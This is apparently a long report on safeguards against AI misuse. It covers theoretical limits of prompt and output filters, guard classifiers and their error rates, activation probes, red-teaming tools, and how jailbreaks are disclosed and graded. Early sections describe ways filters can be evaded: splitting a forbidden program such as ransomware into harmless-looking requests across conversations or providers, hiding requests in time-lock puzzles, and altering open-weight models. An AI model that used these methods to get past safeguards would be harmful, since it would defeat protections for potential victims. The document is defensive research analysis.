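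They also describe a weakness that affects every kind of filter, including those that enforce simple patterns. A user can assemble a forbidden program from parts that are each permitted. Ransomware, for example, locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but each of its functions can have ordinary uses. If a person requests the functions in separate conversations, a filter that judges each answer by itself finds no forbidden text. Splitting the requests among several providers has the same effect, and no provider can then piece the program together from its own records.

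The person still has to know which parts to ask for and how to combine them. Glukhov and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that supplies only letters. Any text can be built from letters, but the model gives no help because the person must already know the text to put them in order. How dangerous this weakness is depends on how much the person learns from the parts, which varies. Experiments on dividing real tasks among models give some idea of this.

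*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), a later paper by Glukhov and others, argues that evaluators should measure how much a model's answers help an adversary work out dangerous information, rather than whether each answer is dangerous. It adds that proper defences against this will inevitably make models less useful to harmless users, which bears directly on the fifth requirement. If a provider blocks every part that might belong to something harmful, it also blocks the ordinary uses of those parts.

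Glukhov and colleagues argue that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security, which often involves managing threats that can't be eliminated. They recommend supplementing filtering with measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

### Why a much weaker filter can miss harmful prompts

A filter can also fail because it has less computing power than the model it protects. Providers keep filters small to save money and avoid delays. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the filter decides quickly after a fairly shallow analysis of the text, while the model may reason about it at length.

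Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this gap can defeat a safeguard. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computing time to solve, even for someone with many computers. In the standard example, the solver must compute *r* raised to the power 2^*t*, modulo *n*, where *n* is the product of two large primes. The maker knows the primes and can use them to take a shortcut. Cryptographers assume, though nobody has proved, that everyone else must do *t* squarings in a row, so the maker can set the solving time by choosing *t*.

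In the proof, such a puzzle hides a harmful request inside a prompt that looks innocent. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but a much faster filter doesn't. The theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a way to generate prompts that make it produce harmful output, such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell those prompts from the harmless ones.

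The theorem proves only that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues built theirs for the proof and concede that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a small filter must fail on any particular commercial chatbot, or how often it would fail. Both would have to be measured on the chatbot itself.

*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the paper, defends the use of a specially built model. An outside body that imposes a filter without access to the models' internals needs the filter to work for all models, so a single counterexample refutes a general guarantee. Model-independent safeguards face the same requirement because, by definition, they have to work on models that nobody has inspected. A cloud host that filters the traffic of whatever models its customers upload is in this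 position, and a customer could have altered a model to get past the filter.

A second theorem concerns filters on the model's output. Ball and colleagues show that for some models and some measures of harm, no efficient filter can distinguish harmful outputs from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. Their measure of harm represents an output's eventual effects in the world, which may take far more computation to work out than the filter can perform. They give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. The theorem is much less relevant to outputs whose harm is easy to recognise, and they note that filters for those are trivial to construct.

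One remedy would be to make the prompt filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues reply that anyone with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would also have to ensure that the filter itself was safe. That reply is less convincing when the concern is misuse, because a provider may trust its model well enough and still want a second check on its users, if it can afford one. The theorem shows that a much weaker filter can't succeed against every model, but not that an equally powerful one would succeed.

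The paper concludes more broadly that safety needs access to a model's architecture and weights, and that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement. In Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), Greg Gluch, a co-author, asks whether people can align language models from the outside without understanding how they work inside, and answers no. The theorem guarantees an exploitable hole only for models like those in the proof, although the headline suggests that every protected product has one.

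If safety does require access to the weights, a check without that access can't guarantee that it catches every harmful prompt. But owners have to grant the access, so a check that relies on it fails the second requirement and does nothing about an altered copy on a private computer. A safeguard meant to cover all models therefore can't filter prompts perfectly, and its designers have to either accept some errors or look for evidence outside the prompts.

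### What follows for an external filter

Accepting errors may be reasonable, because none of these proofs shows that errors are common. Amer and colleagues distinguish the worst case from typical use. If a model could produce any finite text, and no algorithm could always decide whether a text breaks the rule, every filter would misjudge infinitely many texts. But for any fixed pattern of use and any error rate above zero, there is a filter that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted text no more often than that rate. The filter could store a list of correct verdicts for the texts that make up nearly all use, and block the rest. However, no general procedure could compile all such lists.

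A filter with a low average error gives little protection from an attacker, who chooses inputs the filter gets wrong. Amer and colleagues express this as a minimum expected loss for each use of the system, α × σ × λ, where α is the chance that the user is an adversary, σ is the chance that the adversary gets something forbidden past the filter, and λ is the minimum damage that follows. As a hypothetical example, if one use in a million is by an adversary, half of the adversaries succeed, and each success does at least $10 million of damage, the expected loss is at least $5 per use, even if the filter almost never makes a mistake with ordinary users.

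They therefore advise against rules that forbid a system from ever producing a kind of output defined by its meaning or effect. A better rule would set a maximum acceptable error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. An external filter meant to work with any model would need such error rates for several models, including altered ones, since a rate measured on one model may not hold for the next.

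Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can stop every harmful action and nothing else if someone has listed the harmful actions in advance and the monitor can observe and stop every action. Their monitor watches a running program, but these conditions are close to the first and third requirements. A company can apply the same idea to its own logins by requiring a code from a registered phone, a rule the login system can enforce without interpreting any text.

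A safeguard can enforce a rule exactly and still block harmless actions or miss harmful ones. The login rule locks out an employee who has lost their phone, and it doesn't stop a fraudster who persuades someone in the accounts department to pay a false invoice. Amer and colleagues show that when the harm lies in what a message says, a monitor has to interpret the message before delivering it, which brings back the old difficulty of judging what a message means.

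A check at the victim's end avoids some of the limits on filters at the model. Glukhov and colleagues' argument about disguised output depends on the recipient being able to undo the disguise. An attacker can do that with the model's answer, but a phishing email has to make sense to an employee who isn't cooperating. Similarly, a harmful request hidden behind a time-lock puzzle may get past a filter at the model, but the resulting attack still has to reach its target in working form.

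Dividing the task also helps the attacker less at this end, because the attacker usually has to combine the parts before they can do harm. In the break-in case, this happens on the company's own server, where its security staff can look for them. But someone who assembles a weapon in a private laboratory may combine the parts out of sight, and the last evidence anyone else could see may be an order for materials that looks much like any other.

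## Classifiers that read prompts and answers

A filter that makes mistakes can still be useful if the mistakes are rare enough. Several companies have released standalone text classifiers, often called guards, that anyone can run alongside another developer's chatbot. How much a guard helps depends on how accurate it remains on unfamiliar text and on who chooses to run it.

### From a written policy to a decision

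Building a guard starts with a policy, a written description of what counts as harmful. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that the AI developer Reflection released in November 2026. The guard's policy has 14 categories of harm, including fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The developers then need examples of what the policy allows and forbids. For Iris, a panel of language models labelled about 60,000 records as safe or harmful, and a larger model estimated probabilities for another 107,000. The panel agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of answers, so the guard probably learned from some debatable labels.

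Training adjusts the guard's weights until its scores fit the labels. The trained guard works without the policy. It takes a request, with or without the chatbot's answer, and produces 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category.

The company or person running the chatbot chooses the threshold score at which Iris flags a request or answer. At the default of 0.5, Iris wrongly flagged 11.6% of safe requests and 5.8% of safe answers in Reflection's own test, which includes harmless requests in grey areas. With thresholds high enough to keep both error rates at or below 5%, it caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful answers.

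The operator also decides whether to block the text, allow it, or escalate it to a slower check or a person. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, built a pipeline that works this way. It first checks the text against a list of patterns, then runs a simple classifier on an ordinary processor, and finally runs a small neural network on a GPU, the kind of chip that runs large AI models. Each stage handles only what the previous one left undecided. The simple classifier settled 80% of cases with familiar kinds of prompts.

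### Fixed categories and written policies

Meta's Llama Guard (first released in 2023) and Google's ShieldGemma (2024) learned their categories of harm in training. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that covers many guards, lists no version of either that accepts custom categories. An operator who wants a new category has to collect examples and retrain the guard. The first Llama Guard learned from about 14,000 examples, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (2025) learned from 1.19 million.

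OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the operator supplies a policy and the text to judge, and the model reasons through the policy before it gives a verdict. The operator can change the rules by editing the policy. A video game forum could use the model to find posts about cheating, a category that guards built for AI chatbots are unlikely to include.

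OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy include instructions, definitions, criteria and a few borderline examples. Policies of 400 to 600 tokens seem to work best, and the model is slightly less accurate when it judges content against several policies at once. OpenAI has since published ready-made policies, including a set in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

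Despite this flexibility, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better. Reasoning through a policy also takes time and computing power, so for its own products the company uses small classifiers to pick out the text that most needs checking, then applies an internal version of the tool. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power in some launches.

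Complicated policies are harder still. On *SafePyramid* (2026), a three-level benchmark of custom policies, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored about 65 on the two easier levels and 27 on the hardest. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored only 32 on the hardest level. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a newer policy-reading guard that classified 89% of cases correctly on one test and 72% on another.

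Reflection's recent test compared guards of both kinds. The table shows how many harmful items each guard caught when its threshold was set to wrongly flag at most 5% of safe items.

| Guard | Source of its policy | Harmful requests caught | Harmful answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | Training | 78.6% | 93.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Operator's text | 66.1% | 35.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Operator's text | 62.3% | 31.0% |
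| Qwen3Guard 8B | Training | 45.2% | 65.6% |
| Shieldstral 3B, from Mistral | Operator's text | 40.4% | 65.7% |

Iris had an advantage because Reflection wrote the policy, trained Iris on it and built the test. The 5% limit also put gpt-oss-safeguard at a disadvantage, because its scores cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold. With a 10% limit, the smaller version caught 67.4% of harmful answers, nearly twice as many as with the 5% limit.

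Even with these allowances, every guard except Iris missed at least a third of harmful requests and at least a third of harmful answers at the 5% limit. Iris missed almost 39% of requests about chemical weapons.

### Why a text guard fits any chatbot

All chatbots take in and produce text, so a guard that needs only the text can check any of them. The operator doesn't need the chatbot's weights or its developer's help, and can replace the chatbot while keeping the guard.

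A text guard can also keep working when someone alters the model it monitors. Reflection generated its test answers with a mix of ordinary models and models without their usual refusals, and the 93.2% figure covers both. A service that offers an altered open-weight model could therefore still catch much of the model's harmful output by running the guard.

A guard that is easy to attach isn't necessarily accurate everywhere. Reflection designed Iris for English conversations and has not tested it on other languages or on AI agents, which use tools and take actions. A company that moves Iris from a chatbot to an agent would have to measure its error rates again.

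### How much accuracy carries over

Researchers usually compare guards by F1, which combines precision (*P*), the share of flagged items that are harmful, with recall (*R*), another name for the true positive rate. The score is F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), often given on a scale of 0 to 100. It is high only if precision and recall are both high.

The same guard can score very differently on different test sets. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports F1 scores of 61, 38 and 12 on three test sets for OpenAI's Moderation API, a filter that developers can add to their products. A guard that Islam and colleagues trained scored 89 on new examples from its own training source and 69 on a different set.

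Some of this variation reflects disagreement about what is harmful. Ovalle and colleagues used two language models to check the labels in ten public test sets against Reflection's policy, and both models rejected the label for about 16% of items. Removing those items raised Iris's F1 on one set of requests from 77 to nearly 100. With the original labels, Iris averaged 81.6 on requests, slightly below Shieldstral's 81.9.

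*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by applying one set of definitions throughout. Its benchmark, GuardZoo, contains 32,460 samples from nine datasets and covers 15 unsafe categories. Three language models relabelled every sample, and people settled the 12,327 cases on which the models disagreed.

The researchers held back two of the nine sources and trained existing guards on samples from the other seven. The 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3Guard reached an F1 of 91 on new samples from the seven training sources but only 37 on samples from the two held-back sources. Llama Guard 3 fell from 90 to 66. Qwen3Guard's accuracy, the share of all its verdicts that were correct, fell only from 89% to 81%, because most of the held-back samples were harmless and a guard that flags very little gets those right.

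*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found a similar drop without any retraining. Qwen3Guard classified 91% of public test prompts correctly, but only 34% of new ones the researchers wrote, though there were only 145 of these. A version of IBM's Granite Guardian lost just six points on the new prompts, so their difficulty alone can't explain Qwen3Guard's drop. Qwen3Guard may have learned patterns specific to the public tests.

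Mo and colleagues also tested whether a guard does worse when it has to cover every kind of harm. They trained small specialist guards for five groups of harm categories and compared them with a guard of the same size trained on all categories. The specialists had much higher F1 scores on AI agent safety (94 against 81) and higher scores on physical harm (79 against 73) and cybersecurity (84 against 81). They were barely ahead on social harms and slightly behind on non-violent misconduct.

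Broad coverage therefore worsens performance on some harms but not all. The benefit of specialising was also small overall. A system that sent each conversation to the right specialists beat the best single guard by less than half a point at naming the category of harm in familiar material, though its lead was larger on the held-back sources.

Simple classifiers can misclassify unfamiliar material with high confidence. Those that Majhi and colleagues tested matched GPU-based classifiers on familiar sources, but their F1 fell below 43 on new ones. They labeled 72% of the unfamiliar attacks as safe with high confidence, so the pipeline never escalated those prompts to its stronger stage.

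Tests can't rule out failures on inputs that nobody has tried. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for a mathematical guarantee. They trained three guards to detect toxic language. In its last step, each guard represents the text as a list of numbers, **x**, and computes a score that rises with the weighted sum **w**·**x** + *b*.

The researchers collected these lists for 10,000 harmful texts and drew a box around them in a space with one dimension for each number. The lowest score in the box is always at one corner, which is easy to find by taking the lower limit of each number with a positive weight and the upper limit of each number with a negative weight. If that corner scores above the threshold, the guard will flag everything in the box.

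None of the three guards passed, even with several smaller boxes. A box can't pass if it contains a harmful text that the guard misses, and some of the harmful texts scored as low as 0.002.

Kezins and colleagues then tried a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. They fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful texts and calculated how much of each lay above the guard's threshold. The results for the three guards were 90%, 80% and 55%. Lowering the weakest guard's threshold raised its result to 100%, but the guard then wrongly flagged 59 of 100 harmless test texts.

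These results cover only toxic language, the last step of each guard, and guards that the researchers trained themselves. They are consistent with the theoretical limits on filtering by meaning, but they don't give an error rate for any commercial product.

### Classifiers that read the model's internal state

In January 2026, Google and Anthropic both published classifiers built on activation probes. These probes score activations, the numbers that the guarded model computes for each token. The model computes them anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation.

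Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect prompts asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. In very long prompts, harmless text outweighed the harmful part, so this probe missed 99% of attacks. The version the researchers selected, which computes a weighted average for each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest, missed 3%.

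The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions. It missed 8.6% of short attack prompts, 26% of attacks that developed over a conversation, and 42% of attacks that another AI model had rewritten to avoid detection.

The researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the text of each prompt. Its overall error was 2.0%, compared with 2.6% for the probe, on a measure that gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Using the probe for clear cases and sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini produced a lower error than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini products.

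Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier for prompts and another for answers, both trained on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this system refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs.

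They improved it in three steps. First, they replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads each answer together with its prompt. Next, they added a smaller text classifier to screen all traffic and pass on only suspicious exchanges. Finally, they used a probe for the screening instead.

| System | What it reads | Relative computing cost | High-risk bypasses per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
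|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Text | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | Text | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | Text | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | Activations and text | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The first row describes a newer version of the 2025 design. A high-risk bypass is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The last column counts all refusals, including correct ones, so it is roughly an upper limit on the false positive rate.

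The final version guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. In more than 1,700 hours and about 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk bypass but no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Expert testers outside the main programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two text classifiers, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

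### Whether better classifiers are more model-bound

The success of probes suggests that classifiers may become more tied to particular models as they need less compute. The evidence for a similar link with accuracy is weaker.

Anthropic cut the computation its system needs more than fivefold by switching from one text classifier to two, which didn't require the guarded model's activations. Adding a probe then cut it about eightfold further, but only a company that runs the guarded model and can read its activations can make that saving.

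The version with two text classifiers refused less traffic than the final version. The final version had a lower bypass rate, but testers found only one bypass in 198,000 attempts. At the text-only version's rate, they would have found about 1.7, so the difference is weak evidence of an improvement. Better evidence comes from a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, where a probe and a text classifier together let through fewer attacks than either did alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two tend to make different mistakes.

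Iris is the clearest counterexample. It needs less computing power per item than any of the seven open models that Reflection compared it with, and it can check any chatbot. Part of the saving comes from the fact that signs of harm appear partway through a model's layers, which probes also exploit. Reflection kept the first 18 of the 32 layers in one of its own language models and trained the guard to produce its scores from there. Iris therefore depends on its own activations instead of the chatbot's.

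Running even part of a separate model still takes far more compute than running a probe, so a large provider has good reason to use a probe on its own model, perhaps with a text classifier behind it. Another company could in principle use that text classifier, but Anthropic's is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, whose weights are not public.

### Why most alarms are false

In the earlier example of false alarms, one request in 10,000 was harmful and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. If the false positive rate is ten times lower but misuse is also ten times rarer, the share of alarms that are real stays about the same. Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100, or 1 in 100,000, are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of them, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so under 1% of its alarms are real.

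*PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives the general formula, which in simpler notation is:

precision = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*)

Here π is the share of requests that are harmful, *s* is the true positive rate and *f* is the false positive rate. Raising *s* to 100% in the example would add only five true alarms a day. For half the alarms to be real, *f* would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one false alarm for every 100,000 harmless requests.

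The published systems fall well short of that. With the same traffic, Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% would produce about 5,000 refusals a day. Google's probe, at 0.7%, would wrongly flag about 70,000 requests. The 5% limit in Reflection's comparison would allow 500,000, although ordinary traffic probably contains fewer borderline requests than the test.

*PIDS-Bench* (2026) found the same effect in detectors of prompt injection, the use of hidden instructions to hijack an AI system. When one input in ten was an attack, 89% of one detector's alarms were correct. That share fell to 43% when one input in 100 was an attack, and to 7% at one in 1,000.

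A detector's alerts are also less likely to be correct when harmless traffic resembles attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that raised 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. About 12% of its alerts were correct if all the harmless cases were ordinary, but only 4% if they all resembled attacks. Classifiers for cyber misuse face a similar problem because security staff ask many of the same questions as attackers.

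How much false alarms matter depends on what each one triggers. If the classifier in the example blocks the request, one harmless request in 1,000 fails, which a provider might accept. If a person spends five minutes reviewing each alarm, the 10,000 false ones take more than 800 hours of work a day.

A second classifier can reduce that work. If it confirmed 95% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, reviewers would receive about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones. This assumes the two classifiers make largely unrelated mistakes. If both classifiers flag the same harmless questions, the second removes far fewer false alarms.

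### Where the protection stops

Reflection and OpenAI released their guards under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* says that nobody can withdraw gpt-oss-safeguard now that its weights are public. A small company that builds on an open-weight model can therefore add a guard without training one, though it still has to pay for computing power. Iris, for example, needs a high-end GPU.

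A guard only gives a verdict, and OpenAI leaves developers to decide "how, if at all" to use that verdict. A forum can run a guard on incoming posts, and the people posting can't switch it off. A chatbot company can run one on its customers' requests, but customers can avoid it by switching to another service.

An attacker who runs an open-weight model at home is also its operator, so they decide whether to install a guard, where to set its threshold and what to do when it flags their request.

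## Red-teaming tools and the reporting of jailbreaks

Like a text guard, a red-teaming tool works with almost any chatbot because it only needs to send text and read the replies. But it reduces misuse only if someone fixes the weaknesses it finds, and usually only the model's developer or provider can do that.

### How an automated tool works

Most automated tools have three main parts. A connector sends prompts to the model under test and collects the answers. A library supplies the prompts, which usually include harmful requests and known jailbreaks. A judge scores each answer. In an example from OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a community of software security specialists, the prompt asks for someone's phone number and the judge checks the answer for a series of digits. Useful advice on breaking into a server can't be identified by a pattern like this, so for most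 kinds of misuse the judge is another language model or a person.

To test a second model, the tester points the connector at it and keeps the prompts and the judge. Several open-source tools work this way:

- NVIDIA's garak runs a large set of ready-made attacks against a model and reports which ones got through.
- Microsoft's PyRIT is closer to a construction kit. Security professionals use it to design their own tests, including ones that develop over a long conversation.
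- Promptfoo suits developers who want to test a whole application, such as a shop's customer service chatbot, each time they change it.
- Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a general framework for evaluating models. Researchers use it to measure what a model can do as well as what it refuses.

Red-teaming results carry over from one system to another much less well than the tools do. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to use the same model version, instructions and settings as the live service, and to send attacks through the service's filters instead of straight to the model. It also recommends repeating the tests regularly, since a change to any of these can alter the outcome.

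The choice of set-up matters most when a test compares closed and open-weight models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The company tested closed models through their developers' services and ran open-weight models on local machines without safety classifiers. This is a fair way to estimate what a determined misuser could get from each model, but it is less useful to a business that plans to run an open-weight model behind a guard.

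The way a test counts successes can matter as much as the set-up. For example, if each attack in a set works on 1% of attempts, a test that tries each attack once will give a success rate of about 1%. A test that tries each attack 100 times and counts it as successful if any attempt works will give a rate of about 63% (1 − 0.99^100) for the same attacks on the same model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer are based on figures that aren't comparable.

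Judges also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) scored the same answers with eight methods of judging harm. The choice of method and cutoff changed the success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. The experiment covered only two models and two attacks, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### Scale AI's test of cyber misuse

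Scale AI, which tests models for AI developers, businesses and governments, published one of the larger recent comparisons in November 2026. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the company ran 1,849 human-written, single-message prompts against six models that September. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability, from reconnaissance to data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate.

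A language model judged each answer and marked it as a violation if it served attack more than defence and was specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts, or about 810. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%, or at most 18 prompts.

In Scale AI's fuller scoring method, graders first score the request without seeing the answer, because the same prompt can look more malicious beside a dangerous answer than beside a harmless one. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. For example, a user who receives working attack code only has to find a target, while one who receives an explanation of the attack also has to write the code.

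The two scores together determine how serious a finding is. If a model supplies a working scanner to a user who asked to check their own code, the finding is of medium severity, but it is critical if the user named a victim. Graders score the conversation as a whole, so three partial answers that add up to a working tool count as the tool. They also write four versions of a request on the same topic to check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises, since refusing a legitimate request is also a failure.

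Scale AI has a commercial interest in these results because it sells this kind of testing, and its clients include frontier AI developers, the group whose closed models did best. The gap is large enough that the choice of judge is unlikely to explain all of it, but the exact percentages depend on Scale AI's prompts and definition of a violation. Testing with single messages also misses much of what attackers do. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as coding agents that write and run programs, then having experts examine what the agents build.

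The 44% figure probably understates how compliant an open-weight model can be, because users can train away the remaining refusals. The best closed models' low rates show that good safeguards can work on the services that have them. But we can infer little from those rates about how hard it is for an attacker to get help, because an attacker can turn to a more permissive model, as Oathout and colleagues point out.

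### From a finding to a repair

When a tester finds a universal jailbreak for a company's chatbot, they first repeat it to make sure it wasn't a fluke, and record the chatbot's exact version and how they accessed it. The company then has to reproduce the result, judge how serious it is and decide what to change. It might train a classifier on examples of the technique, adjust the model's weights or restrict some accounts. Afterward, it needs to rerun the original tests, along with harmless prompts, to check that the fix works without blocking too many legitimate users.

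An employee who finds a jailbreak can take it straight to the team responsible, but an outsider may be unable to report it at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, identify three obstacles: many developers have no official channel for jailbreaks, the channels that exist usually require confidentiality agreements, and developers grade the reports themselves using unpublished rules. Rich Barton-Cooper has found jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. Both would benefit from better channels, but they also have first-hand experience of the existing ones.

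In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the safety address of the company now called SpaceXAI, which develops Grok. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to this lack of response, because a written record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence. They offer no direct evidence that this was SpaceXAI's reason.

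Anthropic and OpenAI have gone furthest in accepting reports from outsiders, but their terms vary by type of harm. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. Participants need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak outside the programme, even after the company has fixed it.

| Channel | Jailbreaks it accepts | Main terms |
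|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety bounty | Universal, on biological threats | Application and confidentiality agreement; payment possible |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Open to anyone; no confidentiality agreement or payment |
| OpenAI's bounty | On chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Application and confidentiality agreement |
| Google's AI reward programme | None | Google directs reports to feedback tools in its products |
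| SpaceXAI's bounty | None | The company directs reports to an email address |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave slightly overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak related to these weapons. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats, though it promises no reply and gives no grading criteria.

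Anthropic set up the cyber programme after the suspension of Fable 5. Researchers can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider these terms much better than those for biological jailbreaks, and suspect that Anthropic was responding to outside pressure rather than to a difference in risk.

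Google leaves jailbreaks out of its reward programme because, according to SecurityWeek, it doesn't believe such a programme is "the right format for addressing content-related issues", though it still encourages people to report them. Google argues that fixing these issues takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. They also tried Google's feedback tools and found no way to describe a technique rather than a single bad answer, and no way to track a report.

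A specific repair can be quick, since Anthropic had a new classifier for Fable 5 ready within three weeks. But the classifier didn't remove the underlying weakness. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The long-term work Google describes is necessary, but that doesn't explain why a company couldn't accept detailed reports in the meantime.

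Confidentiality is useful because publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed would help criminals. The usual compromise in software security is to keep a flaw secret for a limited time, as Anthropic does when it finds flaws in other organisations' software. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens this period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Anthropic's safety bounty, by contrast, sets no date after which participants may publish.

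Some independent evaluators have adopted similar rules for jailbreaks. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats universal jailbreaks like security flaws, so the organisation warns developers before it publishes. The policy also preserves Transluce's freedom to publish research on a system's flaws. AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluators, requires them to have a disclosure policy of this kind.

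### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

A company that grades jailbreak reports about its own model has a reason to play them down, because a serious jailbreak damages its reputation. Companies that use different criteria may also disagree in good faith about how serious a jailbreak is. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes the scale as modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

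The scale has four criteria. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, and breadth is how many tasks it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A jailbreak that is public gets the full score for discoverability, while one that took months of specialist work gets none.

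The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level if it seems too low for the danger, for example when a fix is unlikely soon, but they can't lower it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw at that time, so a jailbreak that led a model to discover it would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

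A jailbreak's grade can therefore fall without anyone fixing the jailbreak, as soon as another public model or tool provides the same help. This makes sense for a company deciding which fixes are most urgent, but a low grade isn't evidence that the capability is harmless. If a capable open-weight model with weak refusals is released, many jailbreaks of closed models could get lower grades even as attacks become easier overall.

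A published scale makes grades easier to compare but doesn't specify who should assign them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS draft and want developers to let independent experts hear appeals. CNAS proposes that the US government assess each jailbreak using similar criteria, which also include whether the jailbreak works for one message, a whole conversation or a long task by an AI agent.

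### Sharing jailbreaks between companies

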